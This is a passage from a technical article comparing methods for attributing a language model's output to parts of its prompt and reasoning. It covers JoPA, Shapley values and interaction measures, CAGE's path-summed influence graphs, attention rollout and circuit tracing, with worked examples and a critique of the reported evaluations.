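where $p$ is the prompt and $r$ is the stored reply. A prompt of 100 tokens has 161,700 sets of three, too many to try one by one. JoPA calculates a gradient once, to estimate how sensitive the reply is to each token, and starts by masking the $k$ tokens with the largest values. It then picks one masked token and one unmasked token at random, with a preference for large gradients, and swaps them. If the reply becomes less probable, JoPA keeps the swap. Otherwise it undoes the swap and tries another.

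Chang and colleagues tested JoPA on two models with 7 billion parameters, using about 110 prompts from each of three datasets and masking three tokens. On news items, masking the tokens JoPA chose reduced the probability of LLaMA-2's reply to 60% of its original value on average, compared with 91% for the tokens chosen by leave-one-out. The other gaps were much smaller, such as 55% compared with 60% on general instructions.

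This measure favours JoPA, because its search lowers the same probability. A more independent test is to have the model write a new reply to the masked prompt and compare its meaning with that of the original reply. For LLaMA-2, JoPA's choices changed the meaning somewhat more than those of leave-one-out. For Vicuna, the other model, the two methods gave almost the same result. On the news items, the similarity to the original reply was 0.772 with JoPA and 0.775 with leave-one-out.

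JoPA was also faster, taking about 15 seconds per prompt, while the leave-one-out software in this comparison took roughly 20 to 30 minutes. But that software built up the reply one token at a time, and scoring the whole stored reply in one pass would remove much of the gap.

JoPA can find "doctor" and "patient", but the result doesn't show whether they matter only together, because two words that each matter a lot on their own would also make a good set. The set also doesn't show how much each word contributed, which an influence graph needs for its edges.

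### Sharing the credit

Suppose an output scores 1 if the model produces it and 0 if it doesn't, and only two words or phrases in the prompt could affect it. Captum's tutorial describes a case where either is enough, in which a model predicts golf if Dave is a lawyer or if he lives in Palm Coast. With both facts in the prompt, the score is 1. Removing either one leaves the score at 1, so leave-one-out gives each fact 0, even though removing both would lower the score to 0.

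Now suppose the output needs both words. Removing either one lowers the score from 1 to 0, so leave-one-out gives each a credit of 1. Their credits add up to 2, even though the full score is only 1.

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game, avoids both problems. The calculation starts with an empty prompt and adds the words one at a time, in every possible order. A word's value is the average rise in the score when that word is added. If either word is enough to produce the output, the first one added raises the score by 1 and the second leaves it unchanged. Each word comes first in half of the orders, so each gets ½. If the output needs both words, the first leaves the score unchanged and the second raises it by 1, so each again gets ½.

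For a prompt with a set $N$ of $n$ words, the value of word $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where $v(S)$ is the output's score when only the words in $S$ are present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the words in $S$ come before $i$. The values of all the words add up to the difference between the score of the full prompt and that of the empty one, so they never count the same credit twice.

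Shapley values give two words ½ each, whether both are needed to produce the output or either one is sufficient. Someone who wants to stop the model from talking about golf therefore can't tell from these values whether deleting one phrase is enough. A linear formula fitted to all four combinations of the two words, in the style of ContextCite, also gives each word ½ in both cases.

The exact calculation also takes a lot of computation, because it needs the score of every subset, and $n$ words have $2^n$ subsets. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) computes exact values for five components of an AI agent's instructions, which requires scoring 32 combinations. Twenty words would require over a million, and a hundred would require more than $10^{30}$. This is another reason to group tokens. Captum's prompt about Dave has 262,144 subsets of tokens but only 8 subsets of its three groups.

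For longer texts, software averages over a random sample of orders or considers fewer combinations. One version of MExGen removes a unit only in combination with others nearby. In the deletion tests, it scored only slightly higher than plain leave-one-out (57.0 against 54.9 for Llama 3 on the short passages). Joint effects may have been weak in those texts, but a method that combines only neighbouring units would also miss the influence of a fact that appears in both the first paragraph and the last.

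### Measuring the interaction itself

Comparing the effect of two words together with the sum of their separate effects distinguishes the two cases:

$$I(A,B) = v(\{A,B\}) - v(\{A\}) - v(\{B\}) + v(\emptyset)$$

The result is −1 if either word suffices and +1 if the output needs both. In a longer prompt the other words also matter, so *IMPACT-VLA* (2026), a study of models that control robots, averages this difference over many combinations of the remaining inputs. It interprets a positive value as a sign that two inputs complement each other. A negative value can mean that they are redundant or that one suppresses the other. The table shows why, and it includes a fourth case in which the model still produces the output if the prompt has both words or neither.

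| Case | Score with neither, A only, B only, both | Leave-one-out (A, B) | Shapley (A, B) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either word suffices | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0 | ½, ½ | −1 |
| The output needs both words | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1 | ½, ½ | +1 |
| B cancels the effect of A | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, −1 | ½, −½ | −1 |
| One word without the other is harmful | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | +2 |

*Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) avoids the ambiguity by scoring redundancy separately. The score is high only if either input alone would nearly suffice and adding the other would change little.

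The fourth row simplifies an example from *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025), in which a model judges whether a film review is favourable. The review contains the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", and masking "never" turns the judgement negative. Methods that score words one at a time gave positive scores to both "never" and "fails", which is odd because both words are usually negative. In the simplified version, both words have Shapley values of zero, which completely miss the interaction between them.

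Testing every combination soon becomes impossible. A text of 100 words has about 75 million sets of five. Kang and colleagues' method, SPEX, can handle about 1,000 words by assuming that only a few sets have a large effect and that those sets are small. It writes the model's score as a Fourier transform:

$$v(S) = \sum_{T} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\,F(T)$$

Here $S$ is the set of words left in the text, and every possible set of words $T$ has a coefficient $F(T)$. The coefficient is added when an even number of the words in $T$ remain and subtracted when an odd number remain. The fourth row of the table needs only two terms, a constant of ½ and a coefficient of ½ for the pair.

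SPEX finds the large coefficients without trying each set. It designs its masks so that the coefficients fall into 256 groups, and a batch of 256 masked texts gives the total for each group. Since large coefficients are rare, many groups should contain only one large coefficient. SPEX then runs further batches in which it flips certain words, masking those that were present and restoring those that were masked. A coefficient changes sign if its set contains an odd number of the flipped words, so the pattern of sign changes shows which set it belongs to. SPEX chooses the words to flip using an error-correcting code, like those that protect messages sent over a noisy line, and the code also lets it correct some of the errors in the signs.

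On long inputs, SPEX predicted the model's output under random masking up to 20% better than methods that score words separately. In one question-answering example with 128 sentences, the set of three that SPEX ranked most important matched the three that people had marked as necessary for the answer. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that these human annotations only list sentences, whereas SPEX reports how its inputs combine. The match therefore supports the choice of sentences but not the claim that the model used them jointly. The paper also notes that researchers have tested SPEX on only a handful of datasets.

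Kang and colleagues also used SPEX to investigate a mistake. They gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. Yet 92.1% of the time, the model rejected the statement that one should not pull it. Estimated Shapley values attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among four words: "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model was responding to the familiar puzzle rather than the altered one. The four-word set fits that explanation better than "trolley" alone, but an interaction among words in the prompt can't show what the model learned in training.

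SPEX needs about 20,000 runs of the model for 100 words. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces this roughly tenfold by using a second regularity. When a set of words has a large coefficient, the smaller sets made by dropping one word usually do too. In 20 examples from each of two tasks, more than 80% of those smaller sets also had coefficients among the largest.

ProxySPEX runs the model on randomly masked texts and trains decision trees to imitate it. Each split in a tree tests for one word, such as "never" and then "fails", so each path through the tree records a possible interaction. ProxySPEX then calculates the coefficients from the trees without running the model again, and about 200 coefficients were enough to match the trees' accuracy. Across four datasets, it predicted the model's output about 15% to 25% better than LASSO on single words or other single inputs,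 the kind of regression that ContextCite uses. With the same number of runs, SPEX chose which words to remove better than LASSO did on only one of the four datasets.

Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations that the trees do worse when the interactions aren't nested in this way. In the extreme case in the table's fourth row, the average score is ½ whether "never" is present or not, so a tree that chooses its questions one at a time gains nothing by asking about it first. In real sentences, "fails" probably has some effect by itself, so the tree can ask about it first.

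### What an ordinary edge leaves out

Suppose the prompt about Tom's apples states twice that he has 3 boxes, and the model writes "3 × 4 = 12" only if the prompt includes "each holds 4 apples" and at least one of the two copies. Leave-one-out gives each copy 0 and the apples 1, so tracing back from the multiplication leads to the apples but not to the boxes. Shapley values give each copy ⅙ and the apples ⅔. This puts the boxes back in the graph, but they look minor, and edges from single spans can't show that either copy can substitute for the other while the apples are necessary.

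An edge from a set of spans could record this. It would apply only when every span in the set is present:

| Set of spans | Weight of its edge to "3 × 4 = 12" |
|---|---|
| First copy, apples | +1 |
| Second copy, apples | +1 |
| Both copies, apples | −1 |

Adding up the edges that apply gives the right score for any deletion. With the full prompt, the sum is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Without one copy it is still 1, and without both copies, or without the apples, it is 0. No weights on single spans can do this. If deleting either copy changes nothing, both copies must have a weight of zero, so deleting both would also change nothing, but it actually lowers the score to 0.

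Each edge could also have a label for how its spans combine. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026), which compares how different models respond to the same prompt, separates AND interactions from OR interactions among the prompt's tokens. With an OR label, a graph could show the two copies as alternatives without the negative edge that corrects for counting both.

Including sets of spans makes the graph much larger. Twenty earlier spans form over a million possible sets, and both Kang and colleagues and Butler and colleagues warn that people find interactions harder to read than single scores. Keeping the ordinary edges and checking only pairs takes less computation. For 20 spans, this requires 211 passes: one for the full text, 20 for single removals and 190 for pairs. The check would detect two copies of the boxes but not three, because removing any two would still leave one for the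 model to use.

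## How are the scores joined into a graph that leads back to the prompt?

An attribution method scores one output span at a time, so a three-line reply produces three separate lists of scores. CAGE (Context Attribution via Graph Explanations), which Walker and Ewetz published in December 2025, joins the lists into one graph. It turns each list into shares, multiplies the shares along every path from the prompt to the answer, and adds up the products.

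### From raw scores to shares

In Tom's problem, the prompt has phrases about the boxes (P1), the apples (P2) and the 2 he gives away (P3), and the model's reply has the lines "3 × 4 = 12" (G1), "12 − 2 = 10" (G2) and "The answer is 10" (G3). Suppose leave-one-out gives the scores below, in nats. Each row shows what one line of the reply depended on.

| Line | P1 | P2 | P3 | G1 | G2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
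| G1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | – | – |
| G2 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | – |
| G3 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.8 |

P3's score for G1 is −0.5 here instead of the earlier −0.1, to make its effect on the result easier to see.

Older methods take only the chosen output's row and keep only the prompt's columns, which Walker and Ewetz call row attribution. For G3, this leaves 0.2 for P3 and nothing for the boxes or the apples. It discards the largest score in the row, the 1.8 for G2, because G2 is part of the model's output rather than the prompt.

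CAGE weights each line of the reply by how much the answer depended on it. Adding up all three rows without weights would bring the missing phrases back, with 1.5 each for P1 and P2 and 0.5 for P3, but it would treat every line as equally important. If the model had begun with a remark about how common the name Tom is, the sum would include the influence of the word "Tom" on a line that the answer didn't depend on.

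To do this, CAGE sets every negative score to zero, which is known as clipping, and divides each row by its total:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\max(T_{ij}, 0)}{\sum_k \max(T_{ik}, 0)}$$

Here $T_{ij}$ is the raw score of span $j$ for line $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is the weight of the edge from $j$ to $i$. The weights of the edges into each line now add up to 1. For example, G1's positive scores total 3.0, so P1 and P2 each get a weight of 0.5.

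| Line | P1 | P2 | P3 | G1 | G2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | – | – |
| G2 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | – |
| G3 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |

### Adding up the paths

The weight of a path is the product of the weights of its edges. Only one path leads from the boxes to the answer, P1 → G1 → G2 → G3, and its weight is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.27. The apples also get 0.27. P3 has a direct edge of 0.1 and a path through G2 of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, which add up to 0.46. The boxes and apples together get more than half of the credit, whereas row attribution credited the answer to P3 alone.

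Listing the paths by hand soon becomes impossible, because each extra line can double their number. In a reply of 30 lines with every possible edge, over 500 million paths lead from each prompt phrase to the last line. Matrix multiplication adds them up without listing them. Give the matrix $A$ a row and a column for every span, with zeros in the prompt's rows because nothing influences the prompt. The entries of $A^2$ are then the total weights of all paths with two edges, those of $A^3$ cover paths with three, and so on. Propagated influence is the sum:

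$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. To get the expression on the right, multiply the series by $A$, which gives the same series without its first term. So $Y - YA = A$, and therefore $Y = A(I-A)^{-1}$. The series always ends, because every edge runs forward in the text and no path can have more edges than the reply has lines. For Tom's problem it ends at $A^3$, and the row of $Y$ for G3 adds up as follows:

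| Paths to G3 | P1 | P2 | P3 | G1 | G2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One edge | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Two edges | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0 |
| Three edges | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.90 |

Walker and Ewetz also give a step-by-step formula for a single output span $\tau$:

$$a^{\tau} = A_{\tau,:} + \sum_{i=\tau-1}^{1} A_{\tau,i}\,A_{i,:}$$

where $A_{i,:}$ is the whole row for span $i$. Anyone who implements this should be careful, because read literally it covers only paths of one or two edges. It would give the boxes and apples nothing, since they are three edges from G3. The formula works if the program starts with the latest line and updates the coefficients as it goes. Once G2 has passed its credit back, G3's coefficient for G1 has risen from 0 to 0.54, and the program must multiply G1's row by 0.54. The matrix formula avoids the problem.

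The shares of P1, P2 and P3 add up to 1, as they do in every CAGE graph. We can see why by following a random walk that starts at the answer and steps backwards, choosing each edge with a probability equal to its weight. From G3, the walk goes to G2 nine times in ten and to P3 one time in ten. Each step leads to earlier text, and the walk can't stop at a line the model wrote, because the edges into that line have a total probability of 1. So it must end in the prompt. A phrase's share is the probability that the walk ends at that phrase, so the shares add up to 1.

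The numbers for G1 and G2 come from the same walk, which passes through G2 90% of the time and through G1 54% of the time. An analyst can therefore also see which lines of the reasoning carried most of the credit. These figures shouldn't be added to the prompt's shares, because one walk can pass through G2, then G1, and end at P1.

If the output has several spans, CAGE adds their rows. To explain G2 and G3 together, it gives P1 and P2 0.57 each and P3 0.86, for a total of 2. Every selected line counts equally, even if it only restates the line before.

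### What the shares leave out

Clipping removed P3's negative effect on the multiplication, so the final graph has no edge from P3 to G1. Other ways of handling that one score would change P3's share considerably:

| Treatment of the −0.5 | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set to zero, as in CAGE | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| Keep the minus sign | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Drop the minus sign | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.54 |

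All three rows use the same measurements, and each row's values are divided by their total. The three phrases get nearly equal shares when the measurements keep their signs, but P3 gets more than the other two combined when absolute values are used.

Walker and Ewetz defend clipping by arguing that negative weights make the path sum unstable. For example, if a line has one score of 1.5 and another of −1.4, the total is 0.1, and dividing by it gives weights of 15 and −14. Multiplying several such weights along a path quickly produces very large numbers, and a path with two negative edges gets a positive product. They also point out that older methods for tracing influence inside a network, such as layer-wise relevance propagation, discard negative signals for similar reasons.

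Negative influence can matter despite this instability. A system prompt that tells a support agent never to promise refunds may make a promise much less likely without preventing it. Someone investigating the promise would want to know that the instruction had an effect, but a clipped graph gives it no edge. DeltaTrace, by Liang and colleagues, keeps the signs. It calculates each source token's contribution to a single difference in the score of the whole response, so the result separates support from opposition, and analysts can add up the scores of a sentence's tokens.

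Clipping can also make noise look like influence. Suppose a long prompt has 1,000 irrelevant sentences, and small accidents of wording give each a score of either 0.01 or −0.01. Their total effect is close to zero. After clipping, about 500 positive scores remain and add up to 5 nats. G1 received only 3 nats from the boxes and apples, so most of the credit would go to the irrelevant sentences.

Dividing by the total has a different drawback, because it hides how strongly a line depended on its context. If the scores for G1 had been 0.015 instead of 1.5, deleting either phrase would lower the line's probability by only about 1.5%, but P1 and P2 would still get weights of 0.5 each and end up with 0.27. A model that had memorised the puzzle might produce scores this low because the prompt had almost no influence, yet CAGE would still divide the full credit among the phrases. One remedy is to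 show each line's raw total next to its node, so that a reader can tell 3.0 nats from 0.03.

Without the division, the path from the boxes to the answer would weigh 1.5 × 1.2 × 1.8 = 3.24, which is larger than any score in the original table and no longer in nats. P2 would also get 3.24 and P3 only 1.64 with clipping, so P3 would fall from first place to last. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026) describes the general problem in graphs built from attention weights, where influence may grow or shrink merely because of how the edges connect. It therefore keeps only the paths that reach the answer, and rescales their edges so that as much influence leaves each intermediate token as enters it. CAGE already has this property when one traces back from a single answer. For example, the 0.54 that reaches G1 is divided between P1 and P2 with nothing added or lost.

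The path sum also assumes that influence passes through a line as a whole. If G2 depends on G1, CAGE passes the credit back to whatever G1 depended on, in proportion to how much G1 depended on each part. This makes sense in the Tom example, because G2 used the 12 and the 12 came from the boxes and apples. But if G2 had depended only on G1's layout (a short equation on its own line), the boxes and apples would receive the same credit. Smaller spans would help, since an edge could start at the "12" instead of the whole line, but the graph would have many more nodes.

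The same problem affects one of the paper's examples. The prompt lists five facts, the reply repeats facts 2, 3 and 5, and the analyst asks what influenced the last two items in the reply. Row attribution credits facts 3 and 5. CAGE also credits fact 2, and Walker and Ewetz take this as a sign that the model was tracking what it had already listed to avoid repeating it. This is possible, but the later items may also have depended on the first for their format, and CAGE would have credited fact 2 either way.

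### How much does CAGE improve the explanations?

Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with row attribution on Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 models with 4 and 8 billion. Each node was a whole sentence. They computed the raw scores with five methods: leave-one-out, a version of leave-one-out that measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence, ReAGent, integrated gradients, and integrated gradients multiplied by attention. When a method scored tokens, they calculated the score between two sentences by averaging over every pair of tokens in them.

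They used three datasets:

- **Math** has 1,258 school-level word problems, with filler sentences among the real ones. The model answers freely, and the graph explains its last sentence.
- **MorehopQA** has long passages with questions that take several steps. One asks how many letters come between the first and last letters of a film director's first name. The model must work out which film the question means, find that Martha Coolidge directed it, and count the letters in "arth".
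- **Facts** gives the model nine claims from Wikipedia and asks it to list three. The researchers supply the list themselves, so the model scores it but doesn't write it, and the graph explains two of the three items.

On Math, they measured coverage, the proportion of the needed sentences that receive about the right share of credit. If a problem has $n$ needed sentences, each should get between $0.5/n$ and $1.5/n$ of the credit. Tom's three phrases should therefore each get between 0.17 and 0.50. CAGE's shares of 0.27, 0.27 and 0.46 are all within this range, so its coverage is 1. Row attribution gives all the credit to P3, which is too much for P3 and too little for the others, so its coverage is 0.

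Coverage improved in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average. The table shows the mean score with row attribution, followed by the mean score with CAGE:

| Source of the scores | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Qwen 4B | Qwen 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.237 → 0.420 | 0.262 → 0.437 | 0.191 → 0.442 | 0.230 → 0.425 |
| ReAGent | 0.252 → 0.437 | 0.309 → 0.472 | 0.196 → 0.458 | 0.250 → 0.436 |
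| Leave-one-out with divergence | 0.411 → 0.483 | 0.441 → 0.502 | 0.368 → 0.456 | 0.423 → 0.446 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.551 → 0.635 | 0.160 → 0.151 | 0.382 → 0.414 | 0.582 → 0.580 |
| Attention × integrated gradients | 0.518 → 0.621 | 0.148 → 0.153 | 0.353 → 0.378 | 0.406 → 0.399 |

The gain varied widely by method, averaging about 87% for leave-one-out and ReAGent and about 9% for the other three. Even after its gain, leave-one-out placed fewer than half of the needed sentences in the right range. Results also varied between problems, with standard deviations of 0.22 to 0.31. The researchers used 500 problems for the methods that remove or replace text and 250 for those based on gradients. These samples are large enough to establish an average gain as large as leave-one-out's, but not a change as small as 0.582 to 0.580.

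A more serious problem is that coverage rewards evenly spread credit, whether or not the credit is in the right place. For example, if a problem has three real sentences and two fillers, an explanation that gives each of the five a share of 0.20 doesn't distinguish real sentences from fillers. But its coverage is a perfect 1, because each real sentence's share falls between 0.17 and 0.50. Equal shares give perfect coverage whenever the fillers don't outnumber the real sentences. Since CAGE passes credit back from one line to several earlier ones, it may raise coverage partly by spreading credit more evenly. And if the answer depended mostly on one sentence, an accurate explanation would lose points.

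The deletion tests don't have this weakness. The researchers removed the prompt's sentences in order of their scores and measured the area under the curve of the output's probability. A smaller area is better because it means the probability fell sooner. CAGE beat row attribution in all 120 comparisons, which used two versions of this measure, RISE and MAS. The average improvement was 11% for both the larger and the smaller models on MorehopQA and Facts, and 16% for all four models on Math.

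The average gains in faithfulness of up to 40% in the paper's abstract are for coverage. The average gains in the deletion tests were well under half as large.

The gains ranged from large to negligible. With leave-one-out scores for Qwen 3 8B on MorehopQA, the RISE area fell from 0.305 to 0.230, with standard deviations of 0.14 and 0.09. With the divergence measure on Facts, it fell only from 0.185 to 0.184. The 120 comparisons share models, examples and methods, so they are not independent. But a method that spread credit at random would be unlikely to do better in all of them, so tracing through the reply seems to rank the prompt's sentences better than ignoring it does. Row attribution in these tests used only the selected output, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from the path weights and how much a plain sum over the whole reply would have achieved.

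Which scores work better in the graph also depends on whether they are evaluated by coverage or by a deletion test. For Qwen 3 8B on Math, CAGE had higher coverage with integrated gradients than with leave-one-out, 0.580 against 0.425. Leave-one-out did better in the deletion test, with a lower area of 0.154 against 0.196. That result is partly expected, because the leave-one-out scores and the test both replace sentences with the same end-of-text tokens.

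Walker and Ewetz also tested the design itself, on 100 examples from MorehopQA. They compared CAGE with a version that clips the scores but doesn't divide by the total, and with one that uses the raw scores. The table gives the RISE area, where lower is better:

| Model and source of the scores | Row attribution | CAGE | Clipped only | Raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B, leave-one-out | 0.241 | 0.186 | 0.212 | 0.214 |
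| Qwen 3 14B, leave-one-out | 0.179 | 0.139 | 0.183 | 0.180 |
| Qwen 3 8B, attention × integrated gradients | 0.364 | 0.351 | 0.346 | 0.354 |

Their conclusion that relaxing either constraint consistently makes the results worse is too strong. With leave-one-out scores, dividing by the total clearly helps, and on the 14-billion-parameter model the clipped version without it does slightly worse than row attribution. With attention multiplied by integrated gradients, dropping the division makes no real difference. On the larger model, the area is 0.332 either way.

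The evidence for clipping is even weaker. Using raw scores instead of clipped ones barely changes the area, and no version kept the signs while scaling each row to a fixed total. In two worked examples from Facts with neither constraint, values exploded along the paths, negative signs erased the credit of key sentences, and a sentence that nobody had asked about became the only one that seemed to matter. These examples show that multiplying raw scores is unsafe, but not that setting negative scores to zero is the best solution. Dividing each row by the sum of its absolute values would keep the signs and stop values from exploding, because no row could pass back more than it received.

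Another option is to fit the whole graph at once. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) divides a chain of thought into units and builds a structural causal model, a set of equations in which the log-probability of each later unit depends on the units before it. Its method, AttriCoT, estimates each unit's importance in these equations, and the number of forward passes grows only linearly with the number of units. Across five datasets and four reasoning models, AttriCoT's attributions were more faithful than those of the alternatives tested.

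### Tracing attention through the layers

Before CAGE, *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) multiplied edge weights along each path and summed the products to follow information through a model's layers during a single prediction. The nodes in its graph are token states, the vectors that the model holds for each token at each layer. Each edge connects a state to one in the layer above and has a weight based on attention.

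A layer adds its result to the existing vector instead of replacing it, so part of each token's own state always carries over. Abnar and Zuidema account for this by giving half the weight to the token's own previous state and half to attention:

$$A = 0.5\,W + 0.5\,I$$

where $W$ contains the attention weights averaged over the heads. Suppose that the last token gives "boxes" an attention weight of 0.6 in the second layer, and "boxes" gave "3" a weight of 0.8 in the first. After halving, these become 0.3 and 0.4, and the path from "3" through "boxes" to the last token weighs 0.12. The last token may never have attended to "3" directly. Multiplying the matrices of successive layers adds up all such paths, and this method is called attention rollout.

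Attention flow, the companion to attention rollout, treats each attention weight as the capacity of a pipe and calculates the most that could flow from one token to another. A path's capacity is therefore its smallest weight, rather than the product of its weights as in rollout. The computation grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, compared with the square for rollout.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout and flow on a six-layer model that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the verb should be singular to agree with "key". They ranked the tokens by how much replacing each one with a blank changed the prediction, then compared this ranking with the ones from raw attention, rollout and flow. In the last layer, the rank correlation averaged 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow.

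The methods did much less well on DistilBERT, a larger model trained to judge film reviews. There their scores were compared with gradients, and all three correlations were between 0.09 and 0.14. None of these models writes text from left to right. Abnar and Zuidema warned that in models that do, both methods would favour the start of the text, because later tokens can attend to earlier ones but not the other way round.

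Results on later models partly support this. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) applied rollout to six models, including small versions of Qwen2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2. Most of the weight fell on a few unimportant tokens, and the maps for different sentences were hard to tell apart. Such maps are of little use for finding which words in the prompt mattered.

Rollout and CAGE also build their graphs from different nodes, which are token states in rollout and pieces of text in CAGE. When leave-one-out deletes the boxes, the text of G1 and G2 stays the same, but the model recomputes its internal states for those lines, and those states may contain information that the written words don't. A graph of token states could show influence from the boxes passing through the states at G1, while a graph of text assigns all of that influence to the direct edge from P1 to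 G3.

### Tracing the model's internal features

Circuit tracing divides each token state further, into features. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) train a cross-layer transcoder, a substitute for part of the network that reproduces that part's output using a small number of active features. They then build a graph for one prompt and one output token, with the features, the prompt's tokens and the possible outputs as nodes.

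In one example, the prompt is "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and the model completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph has three main routes, one from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each word activates features that promote its first letter in the right position, and these activate features for saying "DAG".

The weight of an edge is the source feature's activity multiplied by the strength of its connection to the target. Ameisen and colleagues hold the model's attention patterns fixed, which makes the connections linear, so the weights of the edges into a feature add up to its activity before a threshold applies. The raw scores in CAGE's table, such as those into G1, needn't add up to any meaningful quantity.

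Nine months before CAGE, Ameisen and colleagues published almost the same calculation for finding the important nodes in a graph. They take the absolute values of the weights or set the negative ones to zero, scale the weights into each node to add up to 1, and calculate $(I-A)^{-1} - I$, which equals $A(I-A)^{-1}$. They use the result mainly to prune the graph. By default, pruning removes about nine tenths of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains. The signed weights can still be used to study the pruned graph.

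They also checked the path sum against interventions. On 20 prompts, they switched off each feature in turn and measured the effect on later features. The rank correlation between the graph's influence scores and the measured effects was 0.72. Influence summed over all paths also predicted effects on the output better than direct edges did. This supports adding up paths in general, but these paths ran between features within a single prediction, not between lines of written reasoning. Errors also built up across layers. When the researchers disturbed both the substitute and the original model, the two models' responses were fairly similar one layer later but increasingly diverged after that.

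Because the attention patterns are fixed, these graphs can't explain why the model attended to particular words. For example, the model continues the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The feature graph traces this output back to the earlier "Sally", but not to the earlier "Aunt", which the model used to find the word to copy. Leave-one-out lets attention change when a word is removed, so a graph of text should give the earlier "Aunt" a heavy edge if removing it makes "Sally" less likely.

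Feature graphs have other gaps. The transcoder doesn't reproduce the network exactly, and the graph represents the difference as error nodes. These have no inputs, so tracing stops there. One prompt used scrambled letters to ask for malware, and almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the model's refusal to its source. The graphs also show only active features by default. If the prompt keeps a "can't answer" feature off and the model invents an answer, the missing feature may be the most important part of the explanation.

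This approach requires the model's weights and a trained transcoder, so it can't be used on models available only through an API. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes a library that builds feature graphs for popular models with public weights, and an interactive website that displays them.

Features can also be grouped back into tokens. Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* to study cases where a system looks up documents before answering and still gets the answer wrong. They added up the feature weights for each token at each layer. This gives a graph of token states like the one in attention rollout, but with weights from circuit tracing. For each of three question-answering datasets, they compared 500 correct answers from Llama 3 8B with 500 incorrect ones.

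The graphs of correct answers had longer paths, more connections and less concentration on a single node. Guo and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise wrong answers from the graph alone, and it was 11.53% more accurate on average than asking the model whether its answer was correct. This baseline is easy to beat, because the classifier had learned from 500 labelled graphs per dataset and the model had no such training. The shape of the graph does contain some information about errors, but a classifier trained on simpler signals, such as the probabilities of the answer's tokens, might do as well.

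The researchers also used the graphs to change the model's behaviour. When the model answered wrongly, it tended to rely on the retrieved documents too early and on the question too little. So they increased attention within the question and reduced attention to the documents in the early layers, and strengthened the question's connection to the answer in later layers. Accuracy on 667 questions with misleading documents rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, or about 34 more correct answers. The researchers had found the pattern in the same dataset, so the gain still needs to be confirmed on new questions.

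## How can long reasoning and conversations be traced?

The graph for Tom's problem has only twelve edges, but a reply of 5,000 tokens contains about 12.5 million pairs of tokens, not counting pairs that include prompt tokens. Most attribution methods explain one output token at a time and start again for the next. Pan and colleagues report that integrated gradients can take over 10 hours to explain one reply of this length. CAGE makes the graph smaller by using sentences as nodes, but scoring each sentence is still slow when the context is long.

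Attribution also assigns the reasoning credit that belongs to the prompt, because each token depends most directly on the text just before it. There is good reason to expect this, but the figures quoted earlier from Pan and colleagues, on how much credit goes to the reasoning and how few important prompt tokens rank highly, come from a single example. Pan and colleagues also describe their attribution method inconsistently, as AttnLRP (which passes scores backward through the network) in the main text and as leave-one-out in an appendix.

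### Scoring a whole span in one pass

FlashTrace, the method that Pan and colleagues propose, explains many output tokens at once. At each layer, attention adds a contribution $\alpha_{ij} v_j$ from source token $j$ to the vector of target token $i$, where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight and $v_j$ is a vector that depends only on the source. FlashTrace scores a contribution $z$ by how much smaller the target vector $y$ would be without it:

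$$\text{score}(z, y) = \max\bigl(0,\ \|y\|_1 - \|y - z\|_1\bigr)$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. If $y$ is (3, −1) and $z$ is (2, 0), the size of $y$ is 4, and without $z$ it would be 2, so the score is 2. If $z$ is (−2, 0) instead, removing it would make $y$ larger, so the score is zero. FlashTrace therefore can't show that a token worked against the output.

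To explain a span $S$, FlashTrace adds up the target vectors of all its tokens, and does the same with each source token's contributions. Since $v_j$ is the same for every target, it can come outside the sum:

$$\sum_{i \in S} \alpha_{ij} v_j = v_j \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_{ij}$$

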